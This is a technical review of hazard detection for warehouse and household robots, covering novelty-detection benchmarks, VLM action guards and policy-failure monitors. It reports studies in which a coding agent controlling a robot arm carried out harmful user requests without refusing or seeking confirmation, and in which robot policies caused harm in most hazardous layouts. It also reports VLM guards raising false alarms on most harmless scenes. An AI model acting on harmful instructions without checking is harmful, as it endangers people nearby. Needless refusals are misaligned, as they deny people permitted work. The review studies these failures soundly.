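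The table compares the four methods on hazards in the aisle.

| Method | Typical misses | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | Novel objects that the network confidently mislabels | Known objects in odd lighting |
| Class-agnostic objectness | Spills, smoke, and things left unlabelled in training | Shadows and floor patterns with clear edges |
| Geometry | Flat debris, water, clear plastic | Empty bags, hanging plastic strips |
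| Open-vocabulary detection | Anything nobody listed in the prompts | Harmless objects that match a prompt |

Geometric methods work well for detecting most solid objects, and the camera methods can also detect flat ones. A robot that combines them still has to judge whether a detected object is dangerous.

### Unknown objects in LiDAR scans

Early benchmarks tested anomaly scores on camera images. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) cites one of these, Fishyscapes (2021), as evidence that detecting unexpected objects was far from solved even on ordinary city streets.

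The benchmark *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tests the same ability with LiDAR. Networks train on 19 known classes and must then flag the LiDAR points on unknown objects. To collect the data, the team drove a car with a 128-beam LiDAR and six cameras through 52 scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The 19 scenes used to train and validate ordinary classification contain only known classes. The other 33 scenes also contain unknown objects, such as office chairs, ladders, shopping carts and fallen signs. The team placed some of these objects on or beside the road and came across others while driving.

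This benchmark counts an object as unknown only if it is novel and is on or right next to a surface where vehicles drive. The scoring leaves out a bench far back on the pavement, for example, so the results give little evidence of how often a detector would raise an alarm over objects like that.

Yan and colleagues use three measures. AUROC is the chance that a random unknown point gets a higher anomaly score than a random known one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of known points that the system wrongly flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged points that are unknown. The table shows some of the results on the test scenes, in per cent.

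| Network and score | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO, own score | 91.7 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| P3Former, rejected by all | 89.8 | 45.9 | 3.5 |
| P3Former, maximum softmax | 26.4 | 99.5 | 0.3 |
| P3Former, energy | 37.9 | 99.8 | 0.7 |
| LCPS (LiDAR only), maximum softmax | 78.8 | 47.3 | 1.1 |
| LCPS (LiDAR only), energy | 46.9 | 82.6 | 0.4 |
| Mask4Former3D, rejected by all | 67.9 | 100 | 12.6 |

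The "rejected by all" score rises when none of the known classes fits a point. LIDO, a network designed to detect objects outside those classes, computes its score from internal features.

With maximum softmax, P3Former did far worse than guessing because it usually gave its labels higher probabilities on unknown objects than on known ones. The energy score was slightly better than maximum softmax on P3Former but much worse on LCPS, so an engineer has to test each score on the network the robot will use.

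LIDO has an AUROC of 91.7%, but its intersection over union (IoU) is low because unknown points are rare. The test scenes contain about 300 of them per scan. Suppose a scan also contains 100,000 known points. At LIDO's false-positive rate, a threshold that catches 285 of the 300 unknown points also flags about 32,700 known ones. The IoU is then 285 / (300 + 32,700), or about 0.9%. Yan and colleagues measured 1.07% with a threshold they had set on the validation scenes, and no other system did better.

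A robot that acted on every flagged point would hardly move. It could discard many false alarms by checking only its own path and waiting until the same object is flagged in several scans. The benchmark doesn't test this because it scores each scan separately. However, Yan and colleagues could set their thresholds using unknown objects in the validation scenes. A warehouse operator can collect some novel objects to set thresholds but can't know whether the next unfamiliar object will resemble them.

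The false alarms also make the system worse at recognizing known classes, because a point flagged as unknown loses its ordinary label. When LIDO also had to flag unknown objects, its mean IoU for known classes on the test scenes fell from 41% to 23%, and its IoU for cars fell from 68% to 39%.

### How averages hide small and distant objects

All these scores count points, and nearby objects produce many more points than distant ones. The LiDAR in DriveOSS spreads its 128 beams over 45 degrees, so they are about 3 cm apart at 5 m and 26 cm apart at 42 m, which is roughly the distance the car in Tempe needed to stop. About ten beams hit a box 30 cm high at 5 m, but only one hits it at 42 m. If the horizontal spacing is similar, the box produces about 70 times fewer points at 42 m.

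Suppose a test contains one cabinet close to the sensor, with 2,000 points, and ten small boxes further away, with 10 points each. A detector that finds the whole cabinet and none of the boxes has a recall of 95% by points (2,000 of 2,100) but only 9% by objects (1 of 11).

Camera images have the same problem. An object of width W at distance Z appears f × W / Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 30 cm box at 42 m is only 14 pixels wide. The warehouse robot has an easier task because it drives slowly and so has to detect the wrap from only about 2.2 m. At that distance, a 30 cm sheet is 82 pixels wide even with a focal length of 600 pixels.

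Anyone judging a detector should therefore ask what share of whole objects it detects at each size and distance, including the distance at which the robot has to start braking. A detector that fails at that distance can still have a good average across all distances.

### Out-of-label hazards in dashcam videos

For *COOOL* (Challenge of Out-of-Label), AlShami, Kalita and colleagues (2024) collected about 200 dashcam videos of hazards, including kangaroos, wild boars, blowing plastic bags and smoke. More than 10,000 of the annotations mark objects smaller than 50 × 50 pixels. Competition entrants had to determine when the driver began to react, which objects were hazardous and what those objects were. The final score is the average of the three accuracies.

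The organisers gave entrants a box around every object, including the hazards. The challenge therefore doesn't test whether a system can find a hazard on its own, which a robot has to do.

The winner among 32 teams scored 0.573 out of 1 on the hidden part of the data and 0.785 on the public part. Picek and colleagues came second, with 0.518 on the hidden part. Entrants had no separate validation data, and Picek and colleagues tuned their system on the public scores, so the hidden scores are the better measure of performance. The table breaks down the hidden scores of their final entry.

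| Task | Simple answer | Score for the simple answer | Picek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the driver reacts | From the first frame | 0.688 | 0.821 |
| Which objects are hazards | All of them | 0.355 | 0.570 |
| What the hazards are | Organisers' captioning method | 0.009 | 0.162 |

The score of 0.821 contributes most to the average, and achieving it did not require recognizing hazards. The team looked for sudden changes in how pixels moved between frames and in how fast the boxes grew, both signs that the car is braking or closing in on something. To find hazards, the team flagged every object that its classifier did not place in a short list of ordinary traffic classes, then removed objects that barely moved across the image. This filter improved the score, but it could remove a distant obstacle straight ahead, which also barely moves until the car is close.

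The second challenge, 2COOOL (2025), asked for written incident reports. Its dataset combines about 700 videos from COOOL and two other collections, DADA and Nexar. Entrants first estimate when the hazard or accident occurs, what kind it is, who is involved and how severe any crash is, and a VLM then turns the answers into a report. *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (2025) describes annotations that also record where the driver was looking. The organisers planned to score the reports automatically on how similar their text was to human-checked descriptions, and to have experts rank the best ones.

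A good report could help engineers search fleet recordings for rare events. It is weaker evidence that a car could have avoided the hazard, because the system may write the report after watching the whole clip. The time estimate is the most useful part for a robot if the system makes it using only the frames available at that moment.

### Does broad pretraining make novelty detection unnecessary?

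A model trained on a large share of the internet's images has probably seen plastic wrap, kangaroos and fallen ladders. *2COOOL*, by AlShami and colleagues, claims that such models may help vehicles recognise out-of-label objects with very little extra training. This is more cautious than claiming that the models can name nearly everything, which would leave few novel objects and may make a separate novelty detector seem pointless.

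The COOOL results give this some support. Without training any model on the benchmark, Picek and colleagues raised their hazard score from 0.355 to 0.535 by filtering objects with a pretrained classifier. A filter based on Molmo, an open VLM with about 7 billion parameters, reached 0.568. Molmo also named far more hazards correctly than the organisers' method.

Molmo still scored only 0.162, even though each answer contained five words and only one had to match. The score fell to 0.069 when the prompt asked for a short sentence instead of likely class names. The classifier with 1,000 classes did worse on these videos than the one with 100, so a longer list of classes didn't guarantee better answers either. Molmo dates from 2024, and larger models available now may do much better, so these numbers are weak evidence about the limits of pretraining.

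DriveOSS gives a different reason for doubt. When Yan and colleagues added a camera to Mask4Former3D, the network got better at recognizing known classes but worse at flagging unknown objects. Its mean IoU for known classes rose from 35% to 48% in the ordinary validation scenes, while its AUROC for unknown objects fell from 71% to 47% with the energy score. However, the network used only the front camera while the LiDAR covered all directions, and the experiment tested an extra sensor, not broad pretraining.

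If a broadly trained model's confidence drops on unfamiliar objects, engineers can detect those objects by setting a threshold on that confidence. If the model labels wrap as a floor marking with high confidence, the robot needs an independent check. The DriveOSS results suggest that today's anomaly scores are too unreliable to be that check on their own. Geometry is a better choice for solid obstacles, because the robot doesn't need to name a ladder to avoid driving into it. For flat hazards such as wrap, a broadly trained camera model may already be the most practical option, provided someone tests it on wrap in the warehouse where the robot will operate.

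### Speed and power on small robots

Anomaly scores add almost no computing time. In DriveOSS, they took at most 0.25 milliseconds per scan, while the underlying networks took 51 to 180 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, which small robots can't carry.

*Energy-Aware Open-Vocabulary Detection Scheduling for Low-Power Robotic Autonomy* (Basit and Shafique, 2026) tested a small open-vocabulary detector, YOLO-World-S, on a wheeled robot searching a room for a bottle or a cup. The detector ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a compact embedded computer, and achieved 4.74 detections a second when 8 were requested. The paper compared the 8-per-second setting with slower fixed rates and with a scheduler that slows the detector when the robot is idle and speeds it up when the target may be in view.

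| Setting | Detections per second | Mean power (W) | Energy per search (J) | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 8 requested | 4.74 | 9.35 | 867 | 7 of 10 |
| Fixed, 5 requested | 3.39 | 8.92 | 1,020 | 7 of 10 |
| Fixed, 2 requested | 1.48 | 8.38 | 1,155 | 7 of 10 |
| Scheduler | 3.12 | 8.86 | 1,114 | 8 of 10 |

The slowest setting used the least power but the most energy, because its searches lasted about 50% longer on average. The scheduler's one extra success could easily be due to chance, with only ten searches per setting.

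For a robot watching for hazards, the gap between detections matters more. At 4.74 detections a second, the warehouse robot drives 0.32 m between detections at its normal speed of 1.5 m/s. At 1.48 a second, it drives 1 m. If processing takes 0.2 seconds, the longest delay is about 0.4 seconds at the faster rate and 0.9 seconds at the slower one, including the wait for the next image. Ignoring any lag in the brakes, the robot would have to detect the wrap from about 2 m away at the faster rate and 2.8 m at the slower one.

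The scheduler would need changes to work for hazards. It runs the detector at its highest rate only once the target may have appeared or is nearby, which suits a search for a bottle. For hazards, the detector should run fastest when the robot is driving fast, before anything has appeared. The tests also used only one prompt at a time, so they didn't measure how well a small computer would handle a list of fifty hazards.

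## Judging whether a change makes the planned action dangerous

Even with a correct map of the crate and the heavier box on top of it, the warehouse robot has to judge the scene together with its planned action. If it labeled the scene simply as safe or dangerous, it would either pull out the crate and make the box fall, or stop when it only needs to drive past the stack.

The instruction alone doesn't settle the matter either. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, define the difference formally for coding agents, language models that write and run programs, in this case to control a robot arm. Let I be the instruction, K the agent's general knowledge and O what it observes. Let h equal 1 if the information in the brackets is enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe. A risk is then one of two kinds:

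- Instruction-explicit: h(I, K) = 1
- Environment-grounded: h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1

An order to ram a shelf is instruction-explicit because the danger is clear from the wording. "Fetch the crate" sounds harmless, and the robot can recognize the danger only when it sees the box that would fall, so a filter that reads only instructions can't catch it. The definition doesn't cover cases where a rack beam hides the box from the camera. Neither the instruction nor the observation then reveals the danger, so the case fits neither kind, even though the box will still fall. The robot has to look from another position before it can judge whether the action is safe.

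Sun and Zhang tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 36 tasks with a simulated arm. In 17 of the tasks (a count inferred from the percentages), a well-meaning user asks for something that would cause harm in that scene. Astra reached an unsafe state in 71% of these tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and in 94% at its highest. No model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode, so the rate was lower at the lowest effort because Astra failed at more of the tasks, not because it was more cautious.

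### Three versions of the same scene

Liu and colleagues built EnvTrap to test whether robot policies notice such changes. Each of its 143 templates produces three layouts with the same instruction and objects. In the safe layout, the usual action completes the task without harm. In the hazardous layout, some objects have moved by up to half a metre, and the same action causes damage or injury. The control layout looks about as different from the safe one as the hazardous one does, but without the arrangement that makes the action dangerous. For example, a heavy object might stand beside its support instead of on top of it.

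Every set of layouts had to pass three checks. The hazardous layout had to stay stable for 30 simulated seconds with no robot acting on it. The target action had to cause harm only in that layout. All five volunteers had to agree that the layouts looked plausible. The templates cover seven types of failure, including loss of support, collisions along the path of a moving part, poor grips and unsuitable materials near heat.

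The team tested five action policies, four of them VLAs (OpenVLA, π0, RT-2 and RDT). The fifth, ACT, is a simpler policy that turns camera images into movements. They also tested two world models, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, which choose actions and predict what the robot will observe next. The table gives results in per cent.

| Model | Harm in hazardous layout | Harm in altered control | Success in safe layout | Actions identical in safe and hazardous layouts |
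|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80.0 | 1.4 | 81.4 | 84.3 |
| π0 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| RT-2 | 81.4 | 0.7 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| ACT | 84.3 | 0.7 | 85.7 | 87.1 |
| RDT | 78.6 | 0.0 | 88.6 | 82.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 81.4 | 0.7 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| DreamZero | 86.4 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 84.3 |

The action policies caused harm in 83.4% of hazardous layouts on average. Every model identified the target object in every scene, so failure to recognize it doesn't explain the harm. The world models did no better, although prediction is part of their design.

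The policies caused almost no harm in the control's altered layouts, so the harm in the hazardous layout is unlikely to come simply from rearrangement confusing them and making them drop things or knock them over. However, the control does not show that the policies recognised its layouts as harmless. Their results were close to those of a robot that blindly replays one movement, which would cause harm in 100% of trials in the hazardous layout and 0% in the control, because the designers had checked that the usual action is harmless there.

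The pattern also appeared on real hardware. OpenVLA, π0 and RDT each attempted one task from every family, 20 times per layout. They caused harm in 82.4% of 420 trials in hazardous layouts and in 1.2% of control trials. They completed only 59% of tasks in safe layouts, compared with 81% to 96% in simulation, so the physical robots were less competent overall. However, the low rate of harm in the controls suggests that this lower competence did not cause the accidents.

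### What EnvTrap leaves open

EnvTrap is a preprint. It includes a conference checklist and an acknowledgment of anonymous reviewers, but doesn't name a venue that accepted it. The main results have no confidence intervals, which matters little when the gap is about 80 points. A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues don't say where they got the weights for RT-2, a Google model. They say only that they used released checkpoints and later trained RT-2 on further tasks. That is a reason to set the RT-2 row aside until they name the source. The average for the other four policies is about 84%, so the conclusion holds without it.

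Two of the seven families fit the design poorly. They involve putting unsuitable material into something hot or running, and the example instructions already name both the material and where it goes, so the risk is instruction-explicit by Sun and Zhang's definition. The paper also keeps heat and appliance settings the same in all three layouts, so it is unclear how moving objects could make the same instruction harmless. The support family, which matches the stacked crate, doesn't have this problem. In simulation, all seven models caused harm in 85% to 95% of the support family's trials.

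Liu and colleagues interpret the results as the models' failure to foresee consequences. For comparison, ten volunteers judged whether the proposed action would cause a hazard in 30 scenes. Their balanced accuracy was 95.7%, so the hazards are visible in the images. But the volunteers had been asked to look for danger, whereas the policies had only been told to do the task. The sample also contained no altered controls, so it can't show whether people would have called a strange but harmless layout dangerous.

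A simpler explanation is that imitating successful demonstrations teaches a policy little about when to stop. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate failures of prediction from errors in perception or movement. The cause affects the remedy, because a policy that has never been shown when to stop might learn to from examples.

### A guard that checks each action

Liu and colleagues found that a separate guard worked better than training a vision-language-action (VLA) model to behave more safely. Without a guard, the trained model still caused harm in 49.3% of hazardous layouts, and its success rate in safe layouts was only 37.9%.

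Their guard is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. They trained it further on examples that each contain an image, a proposed action in words, a label of safe or hazardous, and a sentence describing the result. At run time it works as follows:

1. The policy chooses its next action and places it in a buffer.
2. The guard receives the action and the current camera image, and predicts whether harm will follow.
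3. If it predicts harm, the system blocks the action and the planner looks for another one.
4. Otherwise the arm carries out the action, and the system keeps the prediction to help check the actions that follow.

The next table shows the results in simulation. The held-out templates are the ones the team kept out of the guard's training data.

| Policy | Harm with guard (%) | Harm on held-out templates (%) | Success in safe layout with guard (%) | Time per check (ms) |
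|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 10.0 | 10.7 | 77.1 | 162 |
| π0 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 86.4 | 166 |
| RT-2 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 80.0 | 171 |
| ACT | 7.9 | 8.6 | 82.1 | 158 |
| RDT | 5.0 | 5.7 | 84.3 | 164 |

Harm fell by 76.3 percentage points on average. Three other methods with a similar time limit, such as having the model reason step by step or criticise its own plan, reduced it by 47 to 60 points. The extra training both reduced harm and helped more safe tasks succeed. Without it, the same VLM allowed harm in 25.7% of hazardous layouts, and only 58.6% of safe tasks succeeded.

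The guard also lowers the success rate in safe layouts. For π0, it fell from 95.7% to 86.4%, the largest drop of the five. Whether the guard is worth using depends partly on how often hazardous layouts occur. If a robot meets one on 50 trips in 1,000, the guard prevents about 44 accidents and spoils about 88 harmless trips, or about two for each accident prevented. If it meets one on 1 trip in 1,000, the guard spoils about 105 harmless trips for each accident it prevents. An operator might accept that if the accident would injure someone and a spoiled trip only means calling a worker over, but probably not if the accident would only dent a carton.

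Liu and colleagues measured this loss only in the standard safe layouts. They don't report how often the guard blocks harmless actions in the altered controls, where a cautious model is most likely to raise a false alarm. In the warehouse, this test would involve putting the heavy box on the floor beside the crate and checking that the guard still lets the robot pull. The success score also leaves out what happens after a block, so a robot that avoids the accident by never finishing the task scores the same as one that lifts the box down first.

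The paper is inconsistent about timing. It says that the guard runs before any irreversible action, but also that it runs in parallel with the arm and blocks only the next action. In the 170 ms the guard takes, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 8.5 cm, which may be enough to tip the box. An engineer who copies the design should make the arm wait for the guard's result before a pull, which adds a delay of about a sixth of a second.

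### How well the guard handles new hazards

The guard did almost as well on held-out templates as on the rest, but those templates come from the same seven families and follow the same placement rules. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, proposed hazards without seeing EnvTrap's categories or rules. They kept two tasks, one with a drawer and one with a door, and ran three policies 20 times on each. With the guard, harm fell from 84.2% to 24.2%, which is still more than three times the roughly 7% that remained in the main test. Liu and colleagues also note that the door task resembles one of the families in the training data.

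Results on physical robots were similar, where the guard reduced harm from 82.4% to 19.5% of trials. With the guard, harm still occurred in 5% to 20% of trials involving loss of support, depending on the policy, and in 35% to 50% of those with obstacles in the arm's path. Rates in a real warehouse should be closer to these than to the 4% to 11% measured in simulation. None of the tests involved an attacker who keeps trying new layouts until the guard misses one.

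### Same hazard, different action

A guard can score well by memorising what dangerous scenes look like, without paying attention to the action. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, designed a dataset that makes this harder. It combines hazards and actions in four ways, which the crate can illustrate:

| Scenario type | Warehouse version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal risky | Box on the crate, robot pulls the crate | Risky |
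| Selective risky | Box on the crate and wrap on the floor, robot drives over the wrap | Risky, because of the wrap |
| Decoupled benign | Box on the crate, robot lifts the box down first | Safe |
| Absent benign | No box, robot pulls the crate | Safe |

A model that reacts only to the stack of boxes gets the decoupled case wrong, because the hazard is still in view but the action avoids it.

EMBGuard, a guard model by Choi and colleagues, takes an image and a written action as input. It classifies the action as risky or not, identifies which of seven types of risk applies, such as fire, electricity or crushing, and identifies what in the scene creates the risk. The researchers trained versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters on 15,100 pairs of synthetic images and actions, then tested them on 329 real photographs, many from their own homes.

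EMBGuard's larger version judged 54.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.1 and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three scores are only a little better than tossing a coin, though the paper is right to call EMBGuard competitive with proprietary models. On a smaller balanced sample, people scored 85.6% and EMBGuard 50.5%. EMBGuard scored 71.2% on synthetic images it had not trained on. Its lower score on photographs is a reason for caution about any guard tested only on the kind of images it learned from.

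Much of the error came from false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 83.3% of the harmless scenarios risky. The models also named fire, electrical, slipping and cutting risks too often. They tended to miss crushing risks, such as a box about to fall, as well as contamination and chemical exposure, all of which are harder to see in a single picture.

Naming the hazard correctly matters because the planner uses it to choose a fix. A robot that correctly flags pulling the crate as risky but misidentifies the hazard as the wrap on the floor may clear the wrap and then pull the crate while the real hazard remains. When Choi and colleagues gave planning models the correct risk type and hazard description, 90.4% of the actions the models chose matched a human plan for removing the danger. The share fell to 58.6% when only the hazard description was wrong and to 28.4% when both were wrong. On the real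 photographs, EMBGuard's larger version identified the actual hazard for only 14.6% of the risks it had correctly flagged.

The order of steps can also decide whether a plan is safe. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a household simulator with 161 scenarios and 388 risks. It checks whether the agent takes each safety step at the right time, before or after the risky step it belongs to. A robot that pulls the crate and then picks the fallen box off the floor could pass a check of the final state, but it would fail this one. Agents based on VLMs such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 showed little awareness of such risks. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but often made them less likely to finish the task.

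Choi and colleagues used tasks from IS-Bench to test guards step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 88.2% of the risky steps, but only 22.2% of its alarms were correct.

### Unusual scenes that look dangerous

Models over-warn partly because they treat unusual things as a sign of danger. Indukuri and colleagues tested six VLMs on images labeled separately for hazards and anomalies. They gave the models definitions of both terms and asked for an independent answer on each. When the models reasoned step by step, they found 96% to 99% of the hazards, but only 60% to 73% of the scenes they flagged were actually hazardous.

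Showing the models four labelled examples made them more selective. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of hazard warnings that were correct rose from 73% to 82%, but the share of hazards it found fell from 96% to 88%. The test used equal numbers of images from each of the four classes, so half showed a hazard. These figures imply that false alarms fell from about 36% of harmless scenes to 19%, while misses rose from 4% of hazards to 12%. Changing the prompt reduced false alarms but increased misses, much as raising the threshold would in an ordinary detector. An engineer who changes the prompt to prevent needless halts should therefore measure the misses again.

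In these tests, the models judged whole scenes. They were asked whether "normal interaction" would cause harm, rather than whether a particular action would, and the images were artificial. A high score is useful for an inspection robot that reports dangers to people, but it can't show that a model will distinguish driving past the crate from pulling it.

### Warnings before the point of no return

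Correctly judging that an action is dangerous helps only if the judgement comes in time to prevent the harm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 438 short videos of household robots doing dangerous things, some from a simulator and some from a video generator. In each video, annotators marked when the movement towards danger becomes visible, when the harm becomes unavoidable, and when it happens. The deadline for intervening is 200 milliseconds before the harm becomes unavoidable.

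The table shows when some of the systems gave their warning, as a percentage of all videos.

| System | Before any visible sign | In time | Past the deadline, still avoidable | Too late to avoid harm | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37.9 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.9 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| HD-Guard | 24.9 | 15.1 | 11.9 | 15.8 | 32.2 |

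Even the best of them, InternVL3.5-8B, warned in time in fewer than a quarter of the videos. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged over 90% of the videos, but mostly before anything dangerous had begun. Because every video ends in a hazard, these early warnings still count as detections, and the benchmark can't measure how often a system would stop a robot that was acting safely.

Pu and colleagues' HD-Guard combines a fast model with a slow one. The fast model, with 9 billion parameters, labels each frame green, yellow or red. On green, the robot carries on and the fast model checks one frame per second. Red stops the robot at once. Yellow raises the rate to five frames per second and sends the recent frames to the slow model, which has 30 billion parameters and analyzes what the objects are, how they are moving and what could go wrong. Meanwhile, the fast model keeps labeling frames and can still stop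 the robot.

According to the paper's analysis, this division removed certain kinds of error. On hazards that require reasoning about cause and effect, the slow model alone reasoned incorrectly in 45.6% of cases, and HD-Guard in none. HD-Guard also rarely overlooked an object involved in a fast-moving hazard. But it still missed nearly a third of all hazards, sometimes because the slow model receives only the last two frames. If a worker sets the box down and then walks in front of it, the frame that shows the hazard may no longer be one of those two.

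HD-Guard's average delay is 3.1 seconds, far longer than the 200 milliseconds the benchmark's deadline allows. The table appears to score a warning by the moment in the video at which the system places the danger, leaving out the time the system takes to answer. A warning that counts as in time could therefore reach a real robot after the accident. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard compensates by reacting 2.39 seconds early on average. That still leaves a delay of 0.7 seconds, and a system that warns before any danger is visible is partly guessing. With a delay of 3.1 seconds, the warehouse robot would have to detect the person walking towards it from about 13.4 m away instead of 5.4 m.

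Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, studied early warning using recordings from real mobile robots, indoors and in outdoor crowds. They labelled 34,912 frames as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Three families of vision-language models (Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) then classified each frame from a history of 2 to 32 images, with or without LiDAR and motion data, for a total of 96 configurations.

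Qwen classified the frames best and had the most trustworthy confidence scores, but InternVL gave better early warnings in several configurations. A model chosen for its classification accuracy may therefore be one that detects danger only once it is present. Adding LiDAR and motion data could help, and the effect of a longer history depended on the model. The models ran offline on recordings, so the study doesn't show how many collisions the warnings would have prevented.

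### When a VLM's judgement is good enough

The evidence supports using a VLM as an extra check on a deliberate action, such as a grasp, while the robot is standing still. In that situation, a false alarm causes only a short wait or a call to a worker, and the guard may catch most of the cases the policy would get wrong. The evidence doesn't support relying on a VLM to brake for people. It also doesn't support skipping other checks when the VLM answers "safe", because EnvTrap's guard still missed about a fifth of hazards on real robots.

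The wording of the question also matters. Liu and colleagues tested models on 200 pairs of scenes and report, without giving figures, that the models were much better at recognizing whether one object supports another than at predicting an action's effects. A designer can therefore ask the VLM whether anything is resting on the crate, and program a rule against moving a loaded crate.

For solid objects, the robot can check the same relation from its depth readings. Another object probably rests on the crate if the two overlap when seen from above and

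|z_bottom − z_top| < ε

where z_bottom is the height of the object's underside, z_top the height of the crate's top, and ε a tolerance slightly larger than the depth error, such as 3 cm. The check needs no label for the object and takes almost no time. It doesn't cover a ladder leaning against the crate or a strap tied to it, which is where a VLM can add something. The two checks also share a weakness if they use the same camera, because neither can detect a box outside the picture.

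Most of the VLMs in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The GPT-6 Astra results show that a recent model can still carry out a harmful task without asking, but they come from an agent busy with a task, while a guard has only one question to answer. Before relying on any guard, operators should test it in their own aisles with the box on the crate, beside it and absent, asking each time about both driving past the crate and pulling it. If the camera can't see the top of the crate, the robot should move to get a view of it, and leave the crate where it is if no view is possible.

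## Monitoring the robot's learned policy and setting alarm thresholds

The guard tested with EnvTrap needed a VLM to judge each scene and action. A monitor can instead check the robot's learned policy for signs that it is failing, such as unusual internal features or plans that keep changing. This often takes less computation, because the policy has already computed most of what the monitor needs. The engineer still has to decide how strong a sign must be to trigger an alarm. A robot that makes thousands of checks an hour can easily raise hundreds of false alarms for every correct one.

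### Three kinds of monitor, tested on runway images

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is working in the conditions its designers specified, usually with simple rules and extra sensors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data before the model processes it. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal features or outputs for signs of error. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, so two models trained on the same images can have different scopes. By this definition, monitors that use anomaly scores computed from a detector's logits are OMS monitors, although most papers call them OOD detectors.

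To compare the three, the team trained a small object detector to find the runway in simulated images of a landing approach, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The OOD monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) or number of edges. The OMS monitor flagged detections whose internal features fell outside the ranges recorded for correct detections during training. The table gives percentages of all test images.

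| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together, the monitors catch nearly half of the errors, but they reject 40.8% of all images to do so. They catch errors on 9.7% of images, while rejecting the same number of images at random would catch errors on 8.2%. Among the images they accept, 17.7% still contain an error, compared with 20.2% when there is no monitor. The OMS monitor alone catches nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would, while the other two do only slightly better than random.

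On deliberately corrupted images, the OOD monitor did much better than the OMS monitor. With heavy noise, the detector made errors on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, but the OMS monitor let through errors on 76.9%, probably because the noise had also disturbed the features it uses. In thick fog, the OOD monitor rejected too many images, discarding 95% of them although the detector was right on 71%. An engineer therefore has reason to use both a simple image check for badly degraded input and a check on the model for everything else.

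### Why unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of error

Policies often succeed on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) used a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, to make two simulated robots close a box together. When the boxes had unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs flagged every run, so they detected every failure but also raised a false alarm on every success.

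Models also fail on inputs that fit their training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain (ODD). A European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may still fail to learn it, either because the sign is rare and appears in only a handful of training images or because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would probably flag the Chinese sign, but it is unlikely to flag a sign that was in the training data.

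### Measuring distance from normal features

Many monitors measure how far the model's internal features are from their usual values. Let f be the list of features at one moment, μ their average over normal runs and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are 1 above average, the Mahalanobis distance d is about 1.0. If one is 1 above and the other 1 below, d is about 4.5. Straight-line distance would be about 1.4 in both cases, so it would not distinguish the unusual combination from the common one.

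The distance works best on tasks the monitor has data for. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in VLAs, tested it on four combinations of policy and simulator. The distance's average AUROC, here the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, was 80.3% on tasks used to build the monitor and 67.5% on tasks held back. In one simulator, it fell from 88% to 53%, little better than guessing. A new task changes the features even when the robot performs it well.

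### Detecting plans that contradict each other

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, rather than comparing the scene with past scenes. Many policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. If each plan contains h actions and the robot carries out k of them, two successive plans overlap by h − k actions. A robot whose plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may hit it.

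Two single plans can differ harmlessly, because the policy chooses at random between good options. Sentinel therefore compares many possible plans at once:

1. At each planning step, the policy generates a batch of plans.
2. Sentinel measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed since the previous step.
3. It adds this change to a running total for the run.
4. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold taken from successful runs.

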